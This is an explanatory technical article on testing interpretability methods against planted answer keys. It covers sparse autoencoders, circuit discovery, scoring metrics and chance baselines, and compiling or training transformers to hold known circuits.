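# Testing interpretability methods on models with planted answers that the method cannot see

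## What is being tested and why the answer is planted

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. An interpretability method takes a trained network, or numbers recorded inside it, and returns a claim about how the network works. These claims are hard to check because nobody designed or documented the network's inner workings. Some researchers therefore build test objects around a structure they chose, run the method without revealing that structure, and compare the method's claim with what they put in. They call the record of that structure the answer key, or the ground truth.

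### What a method takes in and returns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In a language model, the list for a single word can have thousands of entries, and researchers picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Most interpretability methods start from activations. Some also use the weights, which are numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterward.

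A feature is a variable that the network represents in its activations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of the word "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Many methods treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation on an input x as

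h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on that input.

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in representing many features, which would explain why individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because such neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

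If features overlap like this, researchers can't identify them by looking at one neuron at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents correspond to features.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a task. The standard small example, which Rai and colleagues retell, comes from a toy language model built of attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. The name "Dursley" has appeared once, split into the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", and now "D" appears again. One head has stored at "urs" the information that the previous piece was "D". A second head uses that information to make the model more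 likely to predict "urs" as the next piece.

Researchers often use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, to find out whether a component matters. They run the network on one input, copy the component's activation, and paste it into a run on a different input. If the second head above carries the name, pasting in its activation from a text about somebody else should change the name the model produces.

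The Dursley example contains two kinds of claim. The claim that two heads and the connection between them produce the behaviour is localisation, which identifies the parts of a network (or of an input) that carry a behaviour. The claim that the first head records the preceding piece of text is recovery, which states what the network represents or computes. An SAE user who says that latent 4,012 stands for "animal" is also making a recovery claim. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests recovery alone, over 84 circuits and 163 components. The agent receives a circuit that is already localised and has to say what each component does, so a good result is no evidence that the agent could have found the circuit.

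### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

People ask for an explanation of a network because they do not know its reasoning, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call evaluating correctness "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes the same problem in image models, where researchers rarely know which visual features in a natural set of photographs cause a prediction and which merely accompany it.

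Most researchers fall back on a proxy score, a measure of an explanation's quality that needs no answer key. For an SAE, this may be reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. For a circuit, it is usually faithfulness, how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the proposed circuit is disabled. For claims about which words of an input mattered, one common score measures how far the prediction falls as words are removed in order of claimed importance. A companion score measures how the prediction changes as the words are added back in the same order.

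Zhou and Shah noticed that a computer can search directly for the explanation that scores best on this last pair of metrics. On a classifier of film-review sentiment, their search reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of five established methods. Optimising for a measure can make it a worse measure (Goodhart's law), but they found little sign of this. The searched explanations also did well on other metrics, and they were competitive with the established methods on tests that had a ground truth. So a proxy score need not be misleading. Zhou and Shah also make a more troubling logical point, that for any explanation method someone can define a metric that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. A high score is therefore good evidence for a method only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the metric.

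Several explanations can also get a perfect score on the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions (rules that combine true-or-false inputs), keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits that replicated the same network's behaviour, more than one possible reading of a given circuit, and several different algorithms that passed the causal tests in use. The degree of ambiguity in large networks is unknown, but the result shows that passing the test does not prove that an explanation is the correct one. Planted circuits and planted features let researchers measure how often proxy scores reward a wrong answer in practice.

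A second substitute is agreement with earlier findings. Researchers have worked out by hand a few circuits in real language models, including one for indirect object identification (completing a sentence with the right one of two names), and a new method can look good by returning the same attention heads. But if the earlier analysts missed a component, a method that also misses it scores better than one that finds it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses four such published circuits as references but does not assume that they outperform the candidates. A method that is itself a language model may also reproduce the well-known circuits from memory, since they are in the published literature.

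The third substitute is plausibility, which means that the explanation makes sense to a person who looks at it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained "significant" brain activity from a standard analysis. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations still correlate with whether the review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) predicts the sentiment more accurately than one would expect from an untrained network.

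A standard statistical correction removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random weights still pass along information about which words are in the sentence, and those words indicate its sentiment. The probe shows only that this information is present, so it would be a mistake to report that the network works out the sentiment. SAEs have similarly produced latents that look interpretable in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Barez and colleagues accept that many of the features SAEs extract from trained models may also be illusory.

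### The planter, the method and the scorer

A planted test divides the work among three roles. The planter makes the test object and writes the answer key. The method gets only the object. The scorer compares the method's output with the key. One person may both plant and score, and a program often does the scoring. Neither the planter nor the scorer must reveal anything about the answer to the method or to the people who choose its settings.

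Here is about the smallest case that still shows something. The planter chooses two directions in three-dimensional space,

φ₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8),

both of length 1 and about 61 degrees apart. Each stands for a variable, say "animal" and "plural". The planter then picks strengths α₁ and α₂ for each of four examples and computes the activation α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂. This small recipe, which turns known variables into activations, is a synthetic encoder.

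| Example | Strengths α₁, α₂ (planter and scorer only) | Activation (the method gets this column) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (0.6, 2.0, 1.6) |
| 4 | 3, 1 | (1.8, 3.0, 0.8) |

The method receives twelve numbers, but not the directions, the strengths or the names of the variables. Strictly speaking, it should not be given the fact that there are two variables either, since that is part of the answer key.

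Suppose the method returns the directions (0.35, 0.81, 0.46) and (0.59, 0.20, −0.78). Both lie in the same plane as the planted pair, so weighted sums of them reconstruct all four activations with no error apart from rounding. Anyone without the key would have to call this a complete success, but the scorer has the key and can see that the directions are wrong. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The first returned direction has a cosine of 0.86 with both planted directions, and the second has a cosine of 0.51 in absolute value with each. The method has found the sum and the difference of the two variables, so anyone using it to locate "animal" would get a direction that mixes animal with plural.

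An SAE is meant to avoid this by using few directions to describe each example. The planted pair needs six non-zero strengths to describe the four examples and the returned pair needs eight, so this criterion favors the planted pair. But four examples are too few to single it out, because any pair of directions that point along two of the four activations also needs only six. With thousands of examples, most of which have only one active variable, these ties disappear and the planted pair needs the fewest non-zero strengths.

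The same division of roles applies to circuits, where the test object is a small network and the answer key lists its working components. It also applies when the planter plants nothing, as in a network with random weights. The key is then empty, so every mechanism a method reports is a false alarm.

### Parameter recovery and blind analysis

Statisticians have long done something similar, called parameter recovery. Before trusting a model on real data, they choose values for its parameters, simulate data from those values, fit the model to the simulated data and check whether the fit recovers the chosen values. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) is a recent example from outside interpretability. It tests a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be distributed. The moral types and biases behind real judgements of this kind are unknown, so Nowak planted a set of them in a simulated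 population of 5.6 million sessions and tested the model on that. All sixteen of his pre-specified checks passed, though he concedes that two are weaker than their titles suggest.

Simulated data can be too clean. One variant keeps more of the irregularities of real data by planting a known effect in it. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares methods for auditing the answers that language models give when they take on different personas. It starts from real answers and shifts those of a few chosen groups by a known amount. A method should flag those groups and no others. The benchmark also includes runs with no planted shift, to measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

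Parameter recovery supplies the known answer, but the practice of hiding it comes from elsewhere. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, begin with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody present knew both of the numbers to be added, and Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been picking up cues that the people around him gave unknowingly. Physicists can also influence their own results without realizing it. Frank Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932, warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". He asked his machinist to make one angle of the apparatus close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not learn the true angle until he had finished everything else.

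Small biases in how an analysis is set up can add up to a false discovery. Klein and Roodman describe a search that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90 per cent of them. If the analysts choose the rules while watching the result, and each rule favours the hoped-for signal by an average of just 1 per cent, they will see an apparent discovery at about three standard deviations. Developers of interpretability methods make similar choices, such as which layer to examine, how large to make the dictionary, and what threshold a head must exceed to count as part of the circuit. A developer who makes these choices while watching the score against the key can introduce the same kind of bias without noticing.

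MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt blind analysis, chiefly to filter out biased inferences. As MacCoun described it to Stanford News (2015), software shows analysts their results with added noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels, and they make their decisions before seeing the real results. They can continue the analysis afterwards, but must report that work as "post-blind", and it counts for less. It seems right to discount a method in the same way if someone improves it after the answer key is released. Blinding also needs more than one party. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, on experimental psychology, calls for at least a data manager who does the blinding and an analyst who designs the analysis. This is close to the split between whoever plants the answer and the method being tested.

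The analogy with physics is imperfect. In a physics experiment, nobody knows the true value, and the software hides a measurement that may itself be wrong. In a planted test, at least one person knows the true answer. The verdict can therefore be firmer, but keeping the answer secret takes some care. Nowak calls his planted population blind analysis by another name, which seems generous. He kept the true answer out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but he is the paper's only author, so he presumably knew the answer when he designed the model. His test is a full case of parameter recovery but only partly blind.

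### What a hidden key leaves untested

A planted answer tests a method only on the kind of structure that was planted, however well the answer is hidden. Recovering φ₁ and φ₂ in the example above shows that a method can find fixed directions when the activations are sums of fixed directions. Barez and colleagues list considerable evidence that some representations in real networks don't have this form, including features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. Since SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums, testing them on sparse sums is a reasonable minimum. Failing that test would be damning, but passing it would be little evidence that they work in the other cases.

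A low score can also mislead. Some planted structures are provably impossible to recover once the signal is weak enough, so a method can score low because the test object was badly made. Test objects also tend to contain features that the planter never thought of as answers. The medical-shortcuts paper tested its method on synthetic images, including a set that contrasted striped shapes with solid ones. The top concepts for that set were "bars" and "cube". "Cube" was not in the answer key, but it was a fair description because every image in the set was rectangular.

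## Deciding what counts as a right answer and how to score it

The scorer has to decide whether "cube" earns a point before seeing any method's output. Otherwise, the scorer can too easily settle doubtful cases in favour of a preferred method. Choosing the scoring rule before anyone builds the test object also helps, because the rule determines what the planter must record. To score individual connections, the planter needs to know every connection that affects the output, and to score when a feature is active, the planter has to save which features were active on every example.

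Choices left open at this stage can change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a 2026 paper on circuits, argues in its full title that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation". In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, and others want to find every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The replacement input in an interchange intervention also matters. If it swaps one name for a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one rather than producing the right name.

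The score itself needs to be tested. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an SAE directly from an answer key, with the planted directions and the exact activations. On one widely used score, which measures how well deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, this perfect SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin also took an SAE trained on a real language model and shuffled its directions among its latents. The damaged SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing and the intact one 0.858, because sparse probing predicts labels from the activity of a few latents and doesn't use the directions. Scoring the answer key and some deliberately bad answers takes little effort and would have exposed both problems.

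### Scoring which parts a method finds

Suppose a network has 1,000 edges (connections between components), and 10 of them form the planted circuit. A method flags 20 edges, 8 of which belong to that circuit.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged edges that belong to the circuit | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Recall | Share of the circuit's edges that the method flagged | 8/10 = 0.80 |
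| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.53 |
| False positive rate | Share of the other edges that the method flagged | 12/990 = 1.2% |

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a method that flagged nothing would classify 990 of the 1,000 edges correctly, more than the 986 this method gets right.

Many methods give every edge an importance score, so the number of flagged edges depends on a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so methods can be compared without choosing one. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A random ranking gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Mueller and colleagues report AUROC for a model they trained to contain a known circuit for indirect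 object identification.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when true edges are rare. For example, a method might rank 1,000 edges with 30 wrong ones first and the only 10 true ones next. Each true edge still outranks 960 of the 990 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.97, even though the top 30 edges are all wrong. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each rank where a true edge appears, is only 0.15. The same thing happens with features that are seldom active. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained classifiers to detect planted features and got a mean AUROC of 0.9999 but a mean F1 of 0.974. It seems sensible to report precision and recall alongside AUROC.

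Without an answer key, Mueller and colleagues rely on faithfulness, which they define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores one candidate answer than another, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. If f = 1, this difference is the same for the circuit as for the whole network. Researchers compute f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges up to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve, called the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is larger for methods that find helpful components. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, called the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is small when the circuits behave like the whole model, including its faults. When the circuit is planted, researchers can also compute precision and recall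 and check how well CPR and CMD agree with them.

The scorer also has to choose whether to count edges or components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits in two ways. The strict test kept only the edges that the discovery method had selected, and the loose test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The loose test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An answer key that lists only components is similarly lenient, because a method can identify the right attention head but be wrong about where its output goes.

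### Scoring what a method recovers

A method that recovers features returns directions in no particular order, so the scorer must first work out which returned direction to compare with which planted one. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to Hyvärinen and Morioka, who proposed it in 2016 for comparing estimated signals with true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a version that compares directions. For L latents with directions w and N planted features with directions φ, all of length 1,

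MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |w · φ|

where the sum runs over matched pairs. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairs. It finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total without having to try them all.

With three planted features and three latents, one can do this by hand. Suppose the absolute cosines are as follows.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
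| Plural | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Past tense | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best of the six possible matchings pairs A with plural, B with animal and C with past tense, for a total of 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2. The other five total 1.8, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, so the MCC is 2.2/3 = 0.73. Taking the largest remaining cosine each time would instead pair C with past tense, A with animal and B with plural, for a score of 0.60.

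Some researchers allow the same latent to match several features. Each planted feature is then matched to its most similar latent, which gives 2.3/3 = 0.77 here because A counts twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared matching with and without reuse on pairs of SAEs and found that reuse gave only slightly higher similarities. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also allow reuse, and they count the features whose best cosine exceeds 0.8. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses 0.7 as its default threshold. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so it is better to choose one in advance.

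Uniqueness is the number of different planted features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the table, A and B are both closest to animal and C is closest to past tense, so uniqueness is 2/3. No latent has plural as its best match, which the MCC of 0.73 does not show.

MCC can also hide missing features, because it divides by the smaller of L and N. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for a test with 16,384 planted features. An SAE that found 4,096 of them exactly would score a perfect 1 while missing three quarters of the planted features. They recommend this setup because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to hold every feature. MCC should still be reported with the number of planted features found.

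A latent can point in the right direction but fire on the wrong examples. To check for this, F1 of firing treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. If a latent fires on 50 examples, the feature is active on 40, and 30 examples have both, then precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The scorer averages F1 over all latents. Chanin found that when SAEs used more latents per example, MCC, which scores direction, stayed high, but for most designs F1 fell once the number of latents per example passed an optimum.

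The original form of MCC, which correlates activity instead of comparing directions, can also give a higher score just because the planted variables are correlated. Suppose a latent follows the sum of two variables with equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two variables. That is 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.95 when ρ is 0.8, although the latent mixes them equally in both cases. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) concludes from examples like this that MCC does not distinguish the quality of a representation from correlations in the planted data. Comparing directions avoids this problem, but overlap between the planted directions can raise the score in a similar way. In the earlier animal-and-plural example, the wrong pair of directions had best-matched cosines of 0.86 and 0.51, which gives an MCC of 0.69.

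### What a method gets by chance

A score of 0.69 is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that had learned nothing would score. Matching raises that baseline, because the scorer uses the answer key to search all the latents for the one closest to the right answer. With thousands of latents, some will be fairly close by luck.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In D dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. Taking the best absolute value among L random directions is roughly like taking the largest of 2L draws from a normal distribution, which gives

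best cosine by chance ≈ √(2 ln(2L) / D)

For 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a baseline of about 0.15. For the 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used, it gives about 0.42. These are slight overestimates, and a finer calculation gives 0.14 and 0.37. One-to-one matching lowers the baseline a little further, because a latent that matches well by chance can count only once. *SynthSAEBench* provides a rough check on the formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an average cosine of about 0.15 between each of its 16,384 planted directions and that direction's nearest neighbour. The formula gives 0.16, and they had pushed the directions apart slightly.

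An average best cosine of 0.4 would be strong evidence of learning in the 768-dimensional test and almost none in the 100-dimensional one. A threshold of 0.8 rules out most chance matches in both tests, because a random direction in 100 dimensions almost never reaches it. In three dimensions, a random direction reaches it one time in five, so ten random latents would "recover" a given feature 89 per cent of the time. Demonstrations on very small examples therefore need particular care.

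For scores that depend on examples, such as F1 of firing, the remedy is to choose the matches on one half of the data and compute the score on the other. This doesn't help with cosines between directions, which don't depend on the examples. One can instead match by firing and score by direction, or match by direction and score by firing, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do for their F1. Either way, the scorer should put random directions through the same procedure and report the result beside the method's. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so it is better to draw the random directions with the same pattern of variation.

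The baseline has to include every choice the method's developer had. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this well. It reports the best matching rate from 500 attempts to align two sets of representations. To estimate the chance level, its code generated 500 random alignments, kept the best, and repeated this 1,000 times. Averaging over single random alignments would have set the chance level too low.

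Fitting a map between the method's output and the planted variables can also produce a match by chance. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) tested whether a fitted map could link each item in one encoder's output to its counterpart in another's. When fitted on 256 example pairs, the map correctly linked about 67 per cent of items for trained encoders and 7 per cent for random ones. With all 20,942 pairs, the random encoders reached about 74 per cent, which would have looked like success if only trained encoders had been tested.

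The score expected by chance can be far from zero. For the angle between two subspaces, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random pairs of the same size in about 4,000 dimensions and found an average angle of 88.7 degrees. Two subspaces that are nearly at right angles are therefore no less related than random pairs.

### When several answers are right

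The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, and one-to-one matching already allows for that. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, also returns each direction with an arbitrary sign, so *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* ignores the sign for principal components but keeps it for SAEs. This seems right, because the latents of a standard SAE cannot have negative activity, so a latent pointing the opposite way from "animal" can only subtract from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more lenient and ignore the sign for SAEs too, by taking absolute values.

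An answer that fails when variables are scored individually can pass when the scoring allows for rotation. If the planter claims only that two variables occupy a certain plane, any two directions that span the plane are a correct answer. The scorer should then fit a linear map from the returned variables to the planted ones and report R², the share of variance that the map predicts. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for individual variables and R² after alignment for subspaces. The wrong pair of directions from the earlier example would get an R² of 1 and an MCC of 0.69. Both numbers are correct, but R² would be the wrong score for anyone who wants to change "animal" without changing "plural".

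Circuits are harder to score because, as Méloux and colleagues found, many circuits can fit the same network, and each can have many readings. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for places where the network might carry out either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches. Across many such networks, fewer than 2 per cent had only one valid match of this kind, and none had only one valid reading of a circuit.

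Larger networks were more ambiguous, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues allow that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it matters a good deal when answers are scored against a single circuit.

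There is evidence of the same problem in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Roughly, a large network has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets produce nearly the same output. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare words also worked on common words and vice versa. The same analysis can detect a difference, as it did in small models trained to use two separate rules. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, were not interchangeable. A scorer therefore can't assume that a circuit is wrong because it differs from the key, or that the difference is harmless.

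The answer key can include equivalent answers. Suppose a planted circuit contains two parallel edges, either of which is enough for the circuit to work. If the key lists them separately, a method that returns only one gets a recall of 0.5 on that part of the key. The planter can instead record the pair as a single item that either edge satisfies. Finding all such alternatives requires a search, which is feasible only for small groups of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pre-trained language models. A group of 15 neurons has 32,768 subsets, and each additional neuron doubles that number.

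*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing whole families of circuits that implement an interpretation, so that differences within a family don't count. A simpler approach is to test whether the circuit the method returns still does the planted circuit's job under conditions that weren't used to find it. This test should supplement edge-level F1, because using it alone would mean relying on faithfulness again, the proxy that the answer key was supposed to replace.

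A test that is too lenient is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables inside a network. A trained function, the alignment map, converts activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

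They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can still lead to any output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Although the theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, researchers could often learn one from limited data. For indirect object identification, flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections came close only on a fully trained model. One incorrect algorithm on a simpler task stayed near 50 per cent even with flexible maps, though Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the maps' limited size.

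These accuracies came from held-out examples, so splitting the data would not have exposed the problem, but a network with random weights did. For a planted test, this means fixing the permitted class of maps beforehand and running the same search on a random network.

### How many planted objects and seeds

Scores vary from run to run because training and evaluation both involve random choices, which a number called the seed determines. Chanin evaluated one SAE with five seeds and worked out how far apart two SAEs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. If each gets one evaluation, the gap must exceed 3.93s, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. For averages over S seeds, the formula is

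t × s × √(2/S)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. That works out at about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. (The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than its own formula gives.) On the noisiest of the bias-removal scores that Chanin highlights, two SAEs with one evaluation each would have to differ by 0.086.

Retraining the method adds more variation. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine of the scores, the best version differed for each seed, so training each version only once could not have reliably shown which was best.

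A comparison also needs several planted objects, since more seeds on one object only give a more precise answer about that object. Suppose the true difference between two methods varies across objects with a standard deviation of 0.10, and seeds add noise of 0.05. Twenty-five runs of both methods on a single object leave a standard error of 0.10 on the average difference. One run of both methods on each of 25 objects reduces the standard error to 0.022. Both methods should get the same objects, so that an unusually easy one helps them equally.

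With that much variation, a test needs roughly 40 objects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, and about a dozen for a difference of 0.10. These numbers depend on the assumed variation, so a small pilot is the best way to choose them. A report of no difference should state the smallest difference that the test could have found, as Bayat Makou and colleagues do for their transfer tests. A test needs more objects if each one gives only a pass or a fail. A method that succeeds on ten objects out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty successes out of thirty lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

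The objects should differ in more than their random seed. Chanin changed how often planted features were active and how much their strength varied, and each time measured the rank correlation between the bias-removal score and the answer key. It ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

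## Planting a known circuit in a transformer

If a fair test needs dozens of networks, researchers need a way to produce many known circuits. They can compile a program into weights, train a network until it follows a circuit they have designed, or write new information into a few weights of an existing language model. The more the result resembles an ordinary trained network, the harder it is to be sure that the planted answer is correct.

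### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what the parts of a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there. MLP layers do this, since they process each position separately. A select-aggregate instruction picks out certain positions and averages a value over them, which is roughly what an attention head does.

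One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The program first creates a variable, is_x, which is 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages is_x over them to get frac_prevs. For the input "xacx", the values are as follows.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
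| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations, from the input through is_x to frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. It translates each operation separately, is_x into an MLP and frac_prevs into an attention head.
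4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in activation space, at right angles to all the others, and never reuses them.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its result to. In this model the list has 14 entries: 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP fills in is_x, the second attention layer fills in frac_prevs, and the last MLP does nothing. The circuit is therefore known, without analysing the network, to be one MLP followed by one attention head.

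*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. No trained network looks like this. Both properties follow from the construction, because step 5 never assigns two variables the same direction and each block contains only the weights its one operation needs. On the model above, a method could find the circuit just by listing the components with nonzero output.

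Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this and left all the other weights unchanged. The "x" model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14, and some of its less important variables ended up in superposition. A model that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Training just one matrix had therefore made the answer key slightly wrong. Lindner and colleagues regard compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

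### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

The alternative is to let training set all the weights, but reward the network for having the right internal structure as well as the right output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this with interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted to build useful knowledge into networks, but the same procedure can plant a circuit.

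The planter writes down a causal graph C, a small diagram of variables and how each depends on the others, and assigns each variable V to some part Π(V) of the network N. Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of a model M on a base input b when V is set to the value it takes on a source input s. The loss for the variable V is

L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s. In words, training makes the same swap in the graph and in the network, and penalises the network when the two outputs differ. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on networks, supports this kind of training.

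Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The planter assigns h₁ to the first input and h₂ to the second. Now take a base input of (false, true) and a source input of (true, false), and copy h₁ from the source. In the causal graph both inputs are now true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so the answer is "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. One training step on a failed swap raises it to 100 per cent.

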